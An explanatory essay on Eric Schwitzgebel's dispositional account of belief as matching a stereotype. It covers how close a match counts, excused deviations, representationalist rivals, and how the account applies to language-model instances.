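# Belief as Matching a Stereotype: How Close a Match Is Enough, for People and for Language Models

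## What it means to match the stereotype of a belief

In philosophy, belief is the attitude a person has toward anything she takes to be true. The encyclopedia article *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives as examples the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4, that God exists and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Belief in this sense implies neither faith nor doubt, and at any given moment a person isn't thinking about most of what she believes. Philosophers write "the belief that P", where P stands for whatever statement the person takes to be true.

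Philosophers disagree about what having a belief consists in. Dispositionalists think it consists in tendencies to behave and react in certain ways, and Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has defended a version of this view since 2002. On his account, a person believes that P if the ways she tends to act, feel and reason match closely enough what people expect of someone who believes that P. What goes on in her brain matters only insofar as it gives her those tendencies. Schwitzgebel developed the account for people and later applied it to robots and language models. How close the match must be matters more for machines, because a machine may have some of the tendencies in full and lack others altogether.

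### Dispositions and stereotypes

A disposition is a tendency that an if-then sentence can describe, such as "if salt goes into water, it dissolves." In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) calls the event that sets off a disposition its trigger and the result its manifestation. He gives the example of Carlos, who is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. Carlos has this disposition at breakfast, before he has tried to start the car.

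A person or thing can have a disposition without currently showing it. Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006, revised 2023) gives the example of Leopold, who can be an excitable man even while he is perfectly relaxed. This makes dispositions a natural fit for belief, since a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Lincoln was a great president. Nearly all dispositions also carry an unstated condition, "all else being equal". Rivers tend to wear away the outer bank at a bend, but not when they are frozen. A tendency is also more than a capacity. A husband may be able to spend time smoothing over quarrels but never tend to do it.

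This use of the word "stereotype" comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and has nothing to do with prejudice. A stereotype is the cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing or a kind of thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes orange fur, stripes and four legs. A white tiger or a three-legged tiger is still a tiger, but not a stereotypical one. Some properties are central to a stereotype, and almost everyone agrees on them, while others are less central. A stereotype can also be wrong. If people picture tigers in African jungles, then living there is part of the stereotype, even though wild tigers don't live in Africa.

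*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) relies by default on the judgement of "our well-educated English-speaking peers" about which dispositions are associated with a belief, and on that of a narrower group for specialised or local terms. These people need not have considered the belief beforehand. Presumably nobody has ever considered the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, yet anyone can work out on the spot that a person who believed it would hesitate to bowl with that ball.

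A dispositional stereotype combines these two ideas into a cluster of dispositions. Schwitzgebel's first example is being hot-tempered. People expect a hot-tempered man to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight, and to feel and express frustration quickly when thwarted. A man with all these tendencies is hot-tempered, and it would be odd to say that he might still lack the trait deep down.

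In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel thinks that believing has the same structure as having a personality trait. Something in extraverts' brains explains why they enjoy parties and talk so much, but he says that any being with exactly the same dispositions would be exactly as extraverted, however different its brain. He presents this view of traits as intuitively plausible but does not try to prove it, so the comparison will do little to persuade a reader who thinks extraversion is a condition of the brain. He supports the comparison by observing that wanting constant attention, liking to take it easy and being unconcerned about the future could each be classed as an attitude or a trait. Such borderline cases are what one would expect if attitudes and traits are the same sort of thing.

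### Beer in the fridge

Philosophers often use the belief that there is beer in the fridge as an example. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper lists some of the dispositions in the stereotype of this belief, and the table states them as if-then tendencies.

| If... | the believer tends to... | Kind of disposition |
|---|---|---|
| someone asks what is in the fridge | say that there is beer | behavioural |
| she wants a beer | look in the fridge | behavioural |
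| a thirsty guest arrives | offer a beer | behavioural |
| the subject crosses her mind | say silently to herself, "There's beer in my fridge" | phenomenal |
| she opens the fridge and finds no beer | feel surprise | phenomenal |
| she wonders whether there is beer in the house | conclude that there is | cognitive |
| the beer seems to have run out unexpectedly | search the fridge anxiously | a mixture |

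Behavioural dispositions are dispositions to speak or move in certain ways. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, so the surprise in the fifth row means the feeling of surprise, whether or not it shows on her face. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to reach a conclusion, form a new desire, or enter some other mental state that is more than a passing experience.

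No one could list every disposition that belongs to the stereotype of a belief. In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel discusses the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous, which normally disposes people to refuse to wear them. But a woman who wants to revolt a suitor might wear a pair because she finds them hideous. Nobody listed this disposition in advance, but anyone who hears of the case sees immediately that she is acting as a person with that belief would.

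No single row is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The best candidate for a sufficient condition is inner assent, the feeling of agreement when she says P to herself, but people sometimes deceive themselves or feel assent to sentences they don't really understand. For some beliefs, what a person says hardly matters. Schwitzgebel describes a man who believes that he is God's gift to women. The man may never say so, even to himself, but he takes for granted that women find him attractive, expects them to welcome his advances, and quickly forgets or explains away the occasions when they don't.

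### What Schwitzgebel added to Ryle

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described belief similarly in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He wrote that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to tell oneself and others so without hesitation and to draw consequences from it. Someone who believes it also tends to skate carefully, to shudder and "to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Readers have usually taken Ryle for a behaviourist, someone who wants to turn all talk about the mind into talk about outward behaviour, but dwelling in imagination on disasters fits badly with that reading. Schwitzgebel claims Ryle, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first and somewhat wavering advocate of his own position.

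Schwitzgebel departs from the older dispositionalists in two ways. The first is that he does not try to define belief in terms that mention nothing mental, as they generally hoped to do. Roderick Chisholm raised the standard objection to that project in 1957. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and wants to stay dry, so any list of the right behaviour has to mention other beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel accepts this objection. He wants to know when it is right to say that a particular person believes that P, and for that purpose he can refer freely to her other beliefs and desires.

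Schwitzgebel's other departure is to give conscious experience full weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care never to show it. A theorist who looks only at outward behaviour can only appeal to what the man would say if the political climate changed. On Schwitzgebel's kind of account, which the entry calls liberal dispositionalism, the disapproval he privately feels and the things he says to himself count at least as much. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe these changes as tweaks to an old view and argue that they fail to save it.

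### The belief box

Most philosophers of mind lean toward a different view, representationalism, which holds that to believe that P is to have a representation with the content P stored in the mind, in a form that reasoning can use. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Kai's mind stores a representation of that fact. Some days later, while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, Kai retrieves the representation from memory and tells her the fact.

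Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, thought of such representations as sentences in an inner "language of thought", much as a spreadsheet program stores in machine code the information that cell A1 contains a 4. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in the person's "belief box". The box is a metaphor for the sentence's role, since the sentence has to be ready for use when she draws conclusions or works out how to get what she wants.

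Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, describes what he calls the industrial-strength version of representational realism, which he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. On this version, believing that P requires, in standard cases, a representation of P, which is either present or absent with only brief or rare exceptions. People act and reason as they do because their minds retrieve particular representations and not other, closely related ones. On this view, how well a person matches a stereotype is only evidence about which representations her mind has stored.

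Schwitzgebel can allow that the stored sentences exist, but he denies that believing amounts to having them. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) compares this to extraversion. A personality psychologist could allow that every extravert might turn out to have a tiny internal switch set to "E" without accepting that being extraverted amounts to having the switch set that way.

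### Superficial and deep accounts

The disagreement is an instance of a more general one, which cats can illustrate. One could say that a cat is anything with fur, four legs, a heart, kidneys and a habit of chasing small animals. Schwitzgebel calls such an account superficial because it identifies being a cat with a pattern in readily observed facts. A deep account appeals to something that explains the pattern, such as DNA or ancestry. If loose matter accidentally formed a molecule-for-molecule copy of a cat, the copy would be a cat on the superficial account but not on a deep account that requires feline ancestors.

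Superficialism about belief is the view that readily observed facts settle what someone believes and that inner architecture does not. Theorists disagree about which facts count as superficial. Behaviourists include only outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience, along with cognitive states that he thinks one could in principle define through behaviour and experience. He excludes brain states and the low-level organisation of the mind. A private feeling can count as superficial because the person who has it usually notices it without any special investigation, whereas she cannot notice the state of her neurons that way.

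Superficial and deep accounts differ on whether someone believes something only when the pattern and the mechanism don't match. The 2012 paper illustrates this with Andi, in whose belief box a 22nd-century brain scanner has found the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall". Andi shows no sign of believing it. When asked, she guesses three feet at most, and she feels surprised when a zookeeper tells her the true figure. Schwitzgebel expects most people to deny that Andi believes the sentence in the box. Some representationalists would reply that a sentence with so little influence on her isn't in the belief box, since being there means playing the right role. That reply is fair, but it brings their view much closer to his. Schwitzgebel answers by looking for the widest gap between mechanism and pattern that their account still permits, then asking whether people would want the word "belief"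 to track the mechanism or the pattern. He bets on the pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, his most persistent critics, think that cognitive science needs a deeper account.

An argument from what people want a word to track makes sense here only because Schwitzgebel offers his account as an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose everyday concept with a clearer, more useful one that stays close to it. He thinks the everyday notion of belief is a bit confused, so he doesn't aim for a perfect fit with ordinary usage. In 2002 he also accepted the use of representational accounts alongside his own, wherever they proved more useful. He has since become more critical of them. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he argues that representationalists have mistaken a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing.

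### Language models, prompts and instances

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Its developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program's estimates fit an enormous body of writing, and they usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model writes a reply by adding one small piece of text at a time. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model to respond to. The model's context is all the text it is working from at a given moment, which normally includes the prompt and the conversation so far. An instance is a model together with the text in its context.

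Thousands of instances of one model can run at the same time with different dispositions, so we have to distinguish what the model is disposed to do from what a particular instance is disposed to do. If a user types that there is beer in the fridge, that instance will tend to mention the beer when the user later asks what to offer a thirsty guest, but an instance without that sentence in its context will not. Practically every instance of a current model will tend to say that Paris is the capital of France, so the distinction hardly matters for that statement.

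### How much of the stereotype?

According to Schwitzgebel, to believe that P is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone with every disposition in the beer stereotype believes that there is beer in her fridge, and someone with none of them does not. Many cases fall in between. A forgetful owner may walk straight to the fridge for a beer but tell a guest who asks that she is out. An instance of a language model may answer questions about the beer correctly and draw the right conclusions, but it cannot open the fridge, and no one has shown that it can feel surprised at finding it empty. Schwitzgebel lets whoever is describing the believer judge what counts as "appropriate", which leaves open how much of the stereotype a person or an instance needs to have.

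## Schwitzgebel's answer: the context decides how close is close enough

In 2002, Schwitzgebel required only that a believer match the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. He gave no percentage and no list of dispositions that every believer must have. What counts as appropriate varies with the context, so he left it to "the ascriber's judgment", meaning the judgment of the person who says that someone has the belief.

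Two people might match the stereotype to the same degree but in different respects. Suppose a man would tell anyone who asked that there is beer in his fridge, but never thinks of going there when he wants one. The forgetful owner goes straight to the fridge when she wants a beer, but tells a guest that she is out. Since believing is just matching the stereotype on this account, the formula is a definition of belief, not a rule for how much evidence to collect before concluding that a person has some further inner state.

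Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, extends the account from belief to attitudes in general, including wanting, fearing, resenting and loving. The main clause of the new version repeats the 2002 formula and adds that the stereotype typically comes from folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds that people use to explain and predict one another. A second clause allows that some attitudes also have conditions of their own. A person presumably can't know that P unless P is true, and perhaps she can't have marital love for Benjy unless Benjy is alive. Schwitzgebel offers this clause "somewhat in the spirit of concession", because he thinks dispositions can often capture such conditions. For example, Benjy's widow may be disposed to try to make plans with him, but she can't be disposed to make plans with him.

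Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows for stereotypes that scientists construct, as well as those of folk psychology. Psychologists could treat different dispositions as central to the belief that P, and a person might then match their stereotype better or worse than the everyday one.

### Share, centrality and possession

Schwitzgebel offers a rough principle for partial matches. The more of the stereotypical dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say she has the belief.

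Two beliefs can have stereotypes that contain almost the same dispositions but differ in which ones are central. Schwitzgebel compares believing that there are eight planets with believing that the number of planets is one less than nine. Someone with either belief tends to look for the missing planet on a chart that shows only seven. Being ready to affirm that the number is one less than nine is central to the second stereotype but at best marginal to the first. The phrase "one less than nine" would rarely occur to most people who know that there are eight planets, so they would match the first stereotype closely and the second a little less well.

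An ascriber can also give some dispositions more weight than others to suit the occasion. Someone choosing a speaker for a debate may care most about what a person sincerely endorses, while someone choosing a housemate may care more about how she lives. So a disposition can count for more either because most people regard it as central to the belief or because it matters to the ascriber at the time.

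Whether a person even has a given disposition can depend on what the ascriber wants to know. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel describes meeting a man called Jerry at a party and forgetting his name a minute later. Whether he was disposed, as he said "Nice to meet you, Jerry!", to give the name if asked for it in the hotel lobby depends on how we imagine the scene. He would give it if the name were still fresh in his mind in the lobby, but not if he were already thinking about something else. Schwitzgebel hesitates to say that there is a definite fact here and lets the purpose of the ascription decide what we should say. If "Jerry" turns out to be an impostor and we want to know whether Schwitzgebel saw through him, we can just say that he believed the man. We need a longer answer if we want to know whether the name has sunk in.

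### Joe's excuses

Joe knows there is beer in his fridge, but he is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest, and he may even deny having it. Nobody would conclude that he doesn't believe the beer is there. Schwitzgebel explains this by saying that dispositions have unstated conditions. Joe tends to agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is physically able to answer and hasn't decided to lie. When one of these conditions isn't met, his failure to agree is an excused deviation, and it counts "not at all" against the belief.

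We can easily explain why someone might not act on a belief. Joe might believe there is beer in the fridge but keep quiet because the sound of his voice would set off a bomb, or because he has blacked out for a moment. But Schwitzgebel finds it difficult, though not impossible, to imagine that Joe fully believes the beer is there and yet feels no surprise on finding the fridge empty.

Now suppose Joe tells his guest that he has no beer. He isn't lying, he has understood the question and he is under no outside pressure. Nothing excuses this deviation, so the natural conclusion is that Joe doesn't realise the beer is there. Other cases are less clear. Suppose Joe's fridge is full of Budweiser, but he thinks Budweiser isn't a kind of beer. His ignorance explains why he says he has no beer, but it doesn't make it quite right to say he believes there is beer in the fridge.

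Schwitzgebel considers a promising rule for separating the excused cases from the unexcused ones, which is to excuse a deviation whenever it stays within a narrow range of circumstances. Joe's deviation does so when he lies or obeys a gunman. Once the gunman leaves, Joe behaves like any other believer, and he may have been telling himself all along that there is beer in the fridge. But when he sincerely denies having beer, we expect him to deviate in many other ways too.

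Schwitzgebel thinks this rule adds nothing of substance. Traffic on Los Angeles freeways slows at around five o'clock on weekdays, and a public holiday doesn't refute that generalisation, because people who make it never meant it to cover every case. Any claim that holds "all else being equal" allows exceptions that leave it broadly intact, so a rule that allows exactly those exceptions only repeats what the phrase already meant. Nobody can list every exception for the freeways either, and Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers of science have learned not to attempt such lists, even for well-established theories.

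For Schwitzgebel, someone ascribing a belief has to judge how wide a range of circumstances a deviation will cause the pattern to fail in, and how much failure in those circumstances matters. The first judgement is empirical, and the second depends partly on the ascriber's purpose. If Joe's tongue can't form the words, that excuses his failure to say them when we want to know what he believes, but not when a doctor is testing his tongue.

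The containment rule suggests how to investigate a doubtful case, even if it is empty as a definition. An investigator can test whether Joe's denial is excused by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the rest of the pattern appears. This works only if the investigator can change the circumstances, or at least knows what Joe does in others.

We also have to limit which excuses we accept. The published version of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) gives the example of a skater who believes the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall through. His malice excuses his silence, but if we could excuse every failure, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless. He says it would be difficult to spell out the principles behind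 this test, and he doesn't attempt it.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a deviation from the stereotype is excused. In the 2008 draft, Schwitzgebel discusses a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air but still believes that it will hold him. Fear of heights may excuse the trembling, but even if it doesn't, the trembling is a small departure from an otherwise close match. An unexcused deviation can also be unimportant because of what we want to know. If we only want to know how a child will do in a quiz on dates, it matters little that she is unsure who the Pilgrims were, as long as she remembers when they landed.

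### Ellen and Geraldine

Excuses don't resolve every mixed case, and Schwitzgebel gives two examples. Ellen took Spanish for four years in high school. She knows words such as *mesa* (table), *oreja* (ear) and *vaca* (cow), and she sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "-a" are feminine. But she has also come across a few words such as *anarquista* and *bolchevista*, which are masculine when the anarchist or Bolshevik is a man, and she uses them correctly. If one of these words came to mind when someone asked her about the rule, she would no longer agree with it, but usually none does.

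It seems acceptable to say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but wrong if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing gender mistakes when she speaks. Schwitzgebel thinks the most careful course is to give neither answer and describe the mix, as the previous paragraph does.

Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She usually won't admit this to herself, and she can criticize a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs while sincerely denying that Adam has any such problem. Yet she feels afraid and suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and when she accuses him she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. When her husband worries aloud about Adam, she defends her son.

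Some philosophers who write about self-deception hold that a person like Geraldine really believes what she claims, others that she believes the opposite, and others that she believes both. Schwitzgebel holds that it isn't accurate to describe her as believing either. One might object that her belief changes with the situation, so that at lunch she believes Adam is innocent and at two in the morning she believes he is guilty. Schwitzgebel replies by asking what she believes at work, when she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about Adam. People don't lose their beliefs when they turn to another subject, so there ought to be an answer, but this view doesn't supply one.

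Geraldine also differs from someone who is just unsure. A person with a confidence of 0.6 that Adam smokes would hesitate, as someone might over the result of an election. Geraldine feels quite confident that he smokes in some situations and quite confident that he doesn't in others, so no single degree of confidence describes her in both.

Schwitzgebel also claims that we could know everything about how Ellen and Geraldine tend to act, feel and reason and still be unable to sort them into believers and non-believers. Once we have described their dispositions, he writes, "There are no further facts to report." He contrasts this with the view that beliefs are sentences stored in a belief box. Someone who holds that view could learn all of Ellen's dispositions and still wonder whether the sentence about nouns is in the box.

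The claim follows from his definition. If believing is just matching a stereotype, a full description of the match can't leave out what the person believes. So the cases of Ellen and Geraldine don't prove the claim independently, and a reader who is sure that Geraldine must believe one thing or the other will see her case as a reason to reject the definition. Schwitzgebel recognises this urge to know what she "really" believes and explains it by our reliance on the stereotypes. Our everyday dealings depend so heavily on people fitting these patterns that we press them to fit. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the urge is mistaken, because people could be under social pressure to be consistent and also have a hidden belief.

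"No further facts" applies only to the question of what someone believes. There is still plenty to discover about why her dispositions are mixed. A draft of the 2002 paper sorts mixed cases into familiar patterns. In it, Schwitzgebel attributes Ellen's case to a failure to connect things she already knows and Geraldine's, with some reservations, to self-deception.

### Scoring Ellen

Schwitzgebel doesn't score beliefs, but some arithmetic can illustrate how the choice of emphasis can change the verdict on Ellen. The table lists eight dispositions from the stereotype of believing that all Spanish nouns ending in "-a" are feminine, and Ellen has six of them. We can give each disposition a weight, then divide the total weight of those she has by the total weight of all those on the list, leaving out any that she lacks with an excuse.

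| Disposition | Does Ellen have it? | Equal weights | Weights for a debate | Weights for correct speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes when someone asks whether the rule holds | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defends the rule against a doubter who names no exceptions | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Offers *mesa* and *vaca* as evidence | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Uses the feminine article with *mesa* | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
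| Uses the feminine article with an "-ista" word for a man | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses a feminine adjective with an "-ista" word for a man | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeats the rule silently while studying | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concludes that an unfamiliar noun in "-a" is feminine | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weight she has / total weight** | | 6/8 | 12/14 | 8/14 |
| **Score** | | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, Ellen scores 0.75. Someone interested in a debate might triple the weight of the first three dispositions, all of which she has, and her score rises to 0.86. Someone interested in her spoken Spanish might instead triple the three that concern articles and adjectives. She has only one of those, so her score falls to 0.57. If we set the threshold for belief at 0.7, Ellen believes the rule when we are thinking about the debate but not when we are thinking about her speech, even though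 her dispositions are the same in both cases.

Excuses can change the verdict too. Suppose we add a ninth disposition, to correct other people who break the rule, and Ellen doesn't show it because she is too polite. Her politeness excuses her, so we leave this disposition out and her score with equal weights stays at 0.75. If we wrongly counted it against her, her score would be six out of nine, or 0.67, which is below the cut-off.

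The score depends on how we divide up the dispositions, and Schwitzgebel says there is no principled line between one broad disposition and a cluster of narrow ones. The table has one row for the article with "-ista" words and one for the adjective. If we split each of these rows in two, one for *anarquista* and one for *bolchevista*, Ellen would lack four of ten dispositions and score 0.6, although her Spanish would be the same.

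A single number also doesn't show which dispositions are missing. A student who lacks the first two dispositions in the table but has the other six also scores 0.75 with equal weights. But she wouldn't endorse the rule when asked, and she would use the feminine article for a male anarchist, which Ellen never does. Schwitzgebel describes the cases between full belief and none as a spectrum with many dimensions, and gives this as one reason simple numbers for degrees of belief are often inadequate.

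The yes-or-no column also simplifies. Ellen says yes to the rule unless an exception comes to mind, but the table records a plain yes. Geraldine would be even harder to put in a table, since her answer to whether Adam smokes depends on her mood and on who is asking. Someone also has to choose the list, the weights and the cut-off, and the arithmetic doesn't settle any of these choices. A score like this would still depend on the ascriber's judgement, though it would make that judgement easier to inspect.

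### Why he calls the looseness useful

Schwitzgebel thinks the looseness makes talk about belief flexible enough to serve people with different needs, as talk about character is. He doesn't regard the looseness as a defect that a better theory would remove, and he calls this approach more useful than one that insists on a yes or no answer to every question about what people believe.

Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash soon after a print job. He should tell his son, who wants to play games on it during a flight, that it's stable, but he shouldn't say that to a friend who wants to print her dissertation chapters. Neither of them needs the full story, and giving both the same short answer would mislead one of them. Character words work the same way. Villia is scrupulously honest about everything except her dating life, so whether to call her honest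 depends on whether the listener is about to lend her money or go out with her. Someone describing her carefully would skip the one-word answer and say where she is honest and where she isn't.

This works because a person who has some of the dispositions in a stereotype generally has most of the others, so a listener who hears that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge can predict a great deal about him. Schwitzgebel concedes that if cases like Ellen's and Geraldine's were the norm, the stereotypes would have little purpose. His defence therefore depends on such cases being unusual, which seems to be true of people. It may not be true of language models, because dispositions that occur together in people need not occur together in a model.

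Schwitzgebel also thinks that context helps explain why philosophers waver and disagree over puzzling cases. If one of them has the debate in mind and another is thinking about Ellen's spoken Spanish, they can give opposite answers while agreeing about everything she tends to do. Once each says which dispositions matter to him, little may remain to argue about. But because the answer depends on context, a listener who doesn't know the context may take "Ellen believes that all Spanish nouns ending in '-a' are feminine" to mean that she gets *anarquista* wrong. For such a listener, Schwitzgebel recommends describing what Ellen tends to do instead of using the word "believes".

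## The rival view: belief is a stored state and the match is only evidence

On Schwitzgebel's account, once we have described how Ellen and Geraldine tend to act, feel and reason, there is nothing left to learn about what they believe. Representationalists think we would still need to learn what information Ellen's mind has stored, and why it affects only some of what she says. For them, matching a stereotype is evidence of belief in the way that a rash is evidence of measles. A patient has measles if the virus has infected him, and his resemblance to the textbook picture affects only how sure his doctor can be. On this view, no amount of matching makes someone a believer, though we can still ask how much of it we need to see before we are confident that they are one.

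### What a stored belief explains

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defended this view against Schwitzgebel in 2018. They hold that believing is a relation to a mental representation made of concepts, roughly as a sentence is made of words. On their view, psychologists have to discover what this relation is by finding the general laws that govern how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They give little weight to everyday judgements about who believes what, and accept that their theory will often fit those judgements badly.

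They mainly object that dispositions don't explain behaviour. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they argue that a tendency to fetch beer likewise needs some event in the mind to set it off. They propose that this event is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel could answer that whatever underlies the disposition causes the behaviour, but then they ask what that is. They think the attempt to match each belief with a kind of brain state has failed, which leaves representations as the answer, and a dispositionalist who accepts that answer has conceded their point.

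Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues published in 1956. People asked to make a pile of the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that someone with the negative instruction has to recognise a spade as a spade and then translate that into "not a diamond and not a heart". Schwitzgebel can count these as two beliefs about the task, just as he distinguishes believing that there are eight planets from believing that their number is one less than nine, but his account gives no reason to predict which group would be slower.

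In another of their experiments, subjects read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then the experimenters flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. The subjects then responded more readily to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them respond more readily to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws such inferences automatically, by applying a rule to the form of the sentence.

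These results are good evidence that the mind uses structured representations for some tasks. But in both experiments people had just read a sentence and were using it, so it isn't surprising that something with that sentence's structure was active. We can't infer that a woman who has known for a week that there is beer in her fridge has had the sentence "there is beer in the fridge" stored all that time. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* contains a similar reply. Schwitzgebel agrees that a deep explanation is better than a superficial one when the evidence supports it, as it does for the claim that the visual system represents motion in regions of the visual field. But he thinks we lack such evidence for a stored P behind each belief that P.

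Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use the theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why Geraldine criticises a friend's parenting when his daughter uses drugs. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict, and they relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that a dull task had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task more highly than those who got $20, supposedly because a dollar was too little to justify lying and it was more comfortable to decide that they had told the truth. In Geraldine's case, the friend's trouble activates both her belief that Adam smokes and her belief that he doesn't, and she relieves the discomfort by being hard on the friend. This explains more than Schwitzgebel's account, which only describes her behaviour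 as part of a familiar pattern. But it depends on dissonance theory being right, and it assumes that Geraldine has both beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

### Failing to store and failing to access

If beliefs are stored sentences, it seems that someone like Geraldine must either have the belief or lack it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply by distinguishing failures of storage from failures of access. A mind that never stored the information, or has lost it, lacks the belief. But a mind can have the information and still fail to retrieve it when it's relevant, for example because the person is tired or because the part of the mind at work can't reach it. Access comes in degrees even if storage doesn't, since some things come to mind at once and others only after several hints.

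They also think that the belief box has misled people. The box stood for the difference between believing something and, say, wanting it, not for a single place where the mind keeps all its beliefs. They prefer to think of beliefs as stored in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could go on believing all three as long as he never considered them together. Fragments also allow Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum to say that while Geraldine is attending to her client and not thinking about Adam, she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't, because both representations stay in storage.

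Moore and Botterill apply the distinction to four of Schwitzgebel's cases and find that they don't all have the same explanation. In the first, you have lost touch with an old friend, Konstantin. After twenty years, you can recall his name only with effort, though you could pick it out of a list or correct someone who got it slightly wrong. After another twenty, you might recall it only when someone reminds you of a vivid incident in which it came up. Moore and Botterill treat this as a problem of access, reasoning that your brain must still store the name if the right prompt can bring it back.

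When Antonio listens to a sermon on the magnificence of creation, he feels sure that there is some higher power. At other times he treats religion as metaphor, and he doesn't defend it in debates. Moore and Botterill say that he holds contradictory beliefs, and that the setting determines which one guides him. His feelings in church support one belief, and the arguments he hears in the seminar room support the other.

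Juliet is a white, politically liberal professor who insists that all races are equally beautiful, but in trials she responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. On Moore and Botterill's account, she has just one conscious belief on the subject, the one she states. They attribute her responses to another informational state, which she can't consciously reach but which a test of skin conductivity might detect. They cite blindsight as evidence for separate streams of processing. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can identify shapes there and steer around obstacles. Blindsight shows that information can guide behaviour without reaching consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether this happens in Juliet.

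In Moore and Botterill's version of a case from Schwitzgebel, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife about it and works out how much longer the journey will take. The next morning he drives to the bridge as usual. Moore and Botterill offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ben's old belief about the best route may still be controlling what he does, or he may be following a habit because, half asleep, he has failed to retrieve what he learned the day before.

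These explanations are useful because they lead us to expect different things. A word from his wife as he started the car would probably correct Ben at once, while no reminder is likely to change how Juliet responds to a photograph. We couldn't tell this just from hearing that each of them partly matches a stereotype. But Schwitzgebel can accept such explanations and deny only that they tell us what Ben and Juliet believe. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, he argues that we can't make sense of the claim that someone believes both P and its opposite until we hear in which respects he acts and reacts like each kind of believer. Once we have that dispositional description, talk of two beliefs adds nothing. He allows that there might be good reasons to say such a person has contradictory representations, but he says that "representation is not belief".

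The four cases don't decide between the two views. Moore and Botterill have answered the objection that representationalists can't handle mixed cases, but they haven't shown that calling the cases in-between is wrong. They themselves say the most natural response is that each of the four believes in some respects and not in others.

### Beliefs with no stereotype to match

In the other half of their case, Moore and Botterill attack dispositional stereotypes. They start from Chisholm's point that what a person does depends on her other beliefs and desires as well as on the belief in question. Socrates believed the cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Schwitzgebel would treat him as an exception to the stereotype and explain the exception by his other attitudes. Moore and Botterill think it is wrong to treat such cases as exceptions, because a belief doesn't incline anyone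 to do anything until it combines with other states of mind. They sort beliefs into three classes by how regularly the beliefs combine with people's desires.

Some beliefs are usually linked to common desires. People who believe it is raining generally want to stay dry, so they take umbrellas. The belief that there is beer in the fridge is another example, and Moore and Botterill say that philosophers who defend dispositional accounts of belief always choose examples of this kind. Even these stereotypes depend more on shared customs and preferences than on the content of the belief. Someone who hated alcohol might throw the beer out or leave the house.

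Other beliefs constantly affect what people do, but not in any one way. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may get up if she has a train to catch, or go back to sleep if she wants a rest. What she does also depends on whether she is at home, at an airport, on a motorway or on a battlefield. A list of what people tend to do when they believe it is 6.30 would never end, because it would have to cover every combination of situation and desire.

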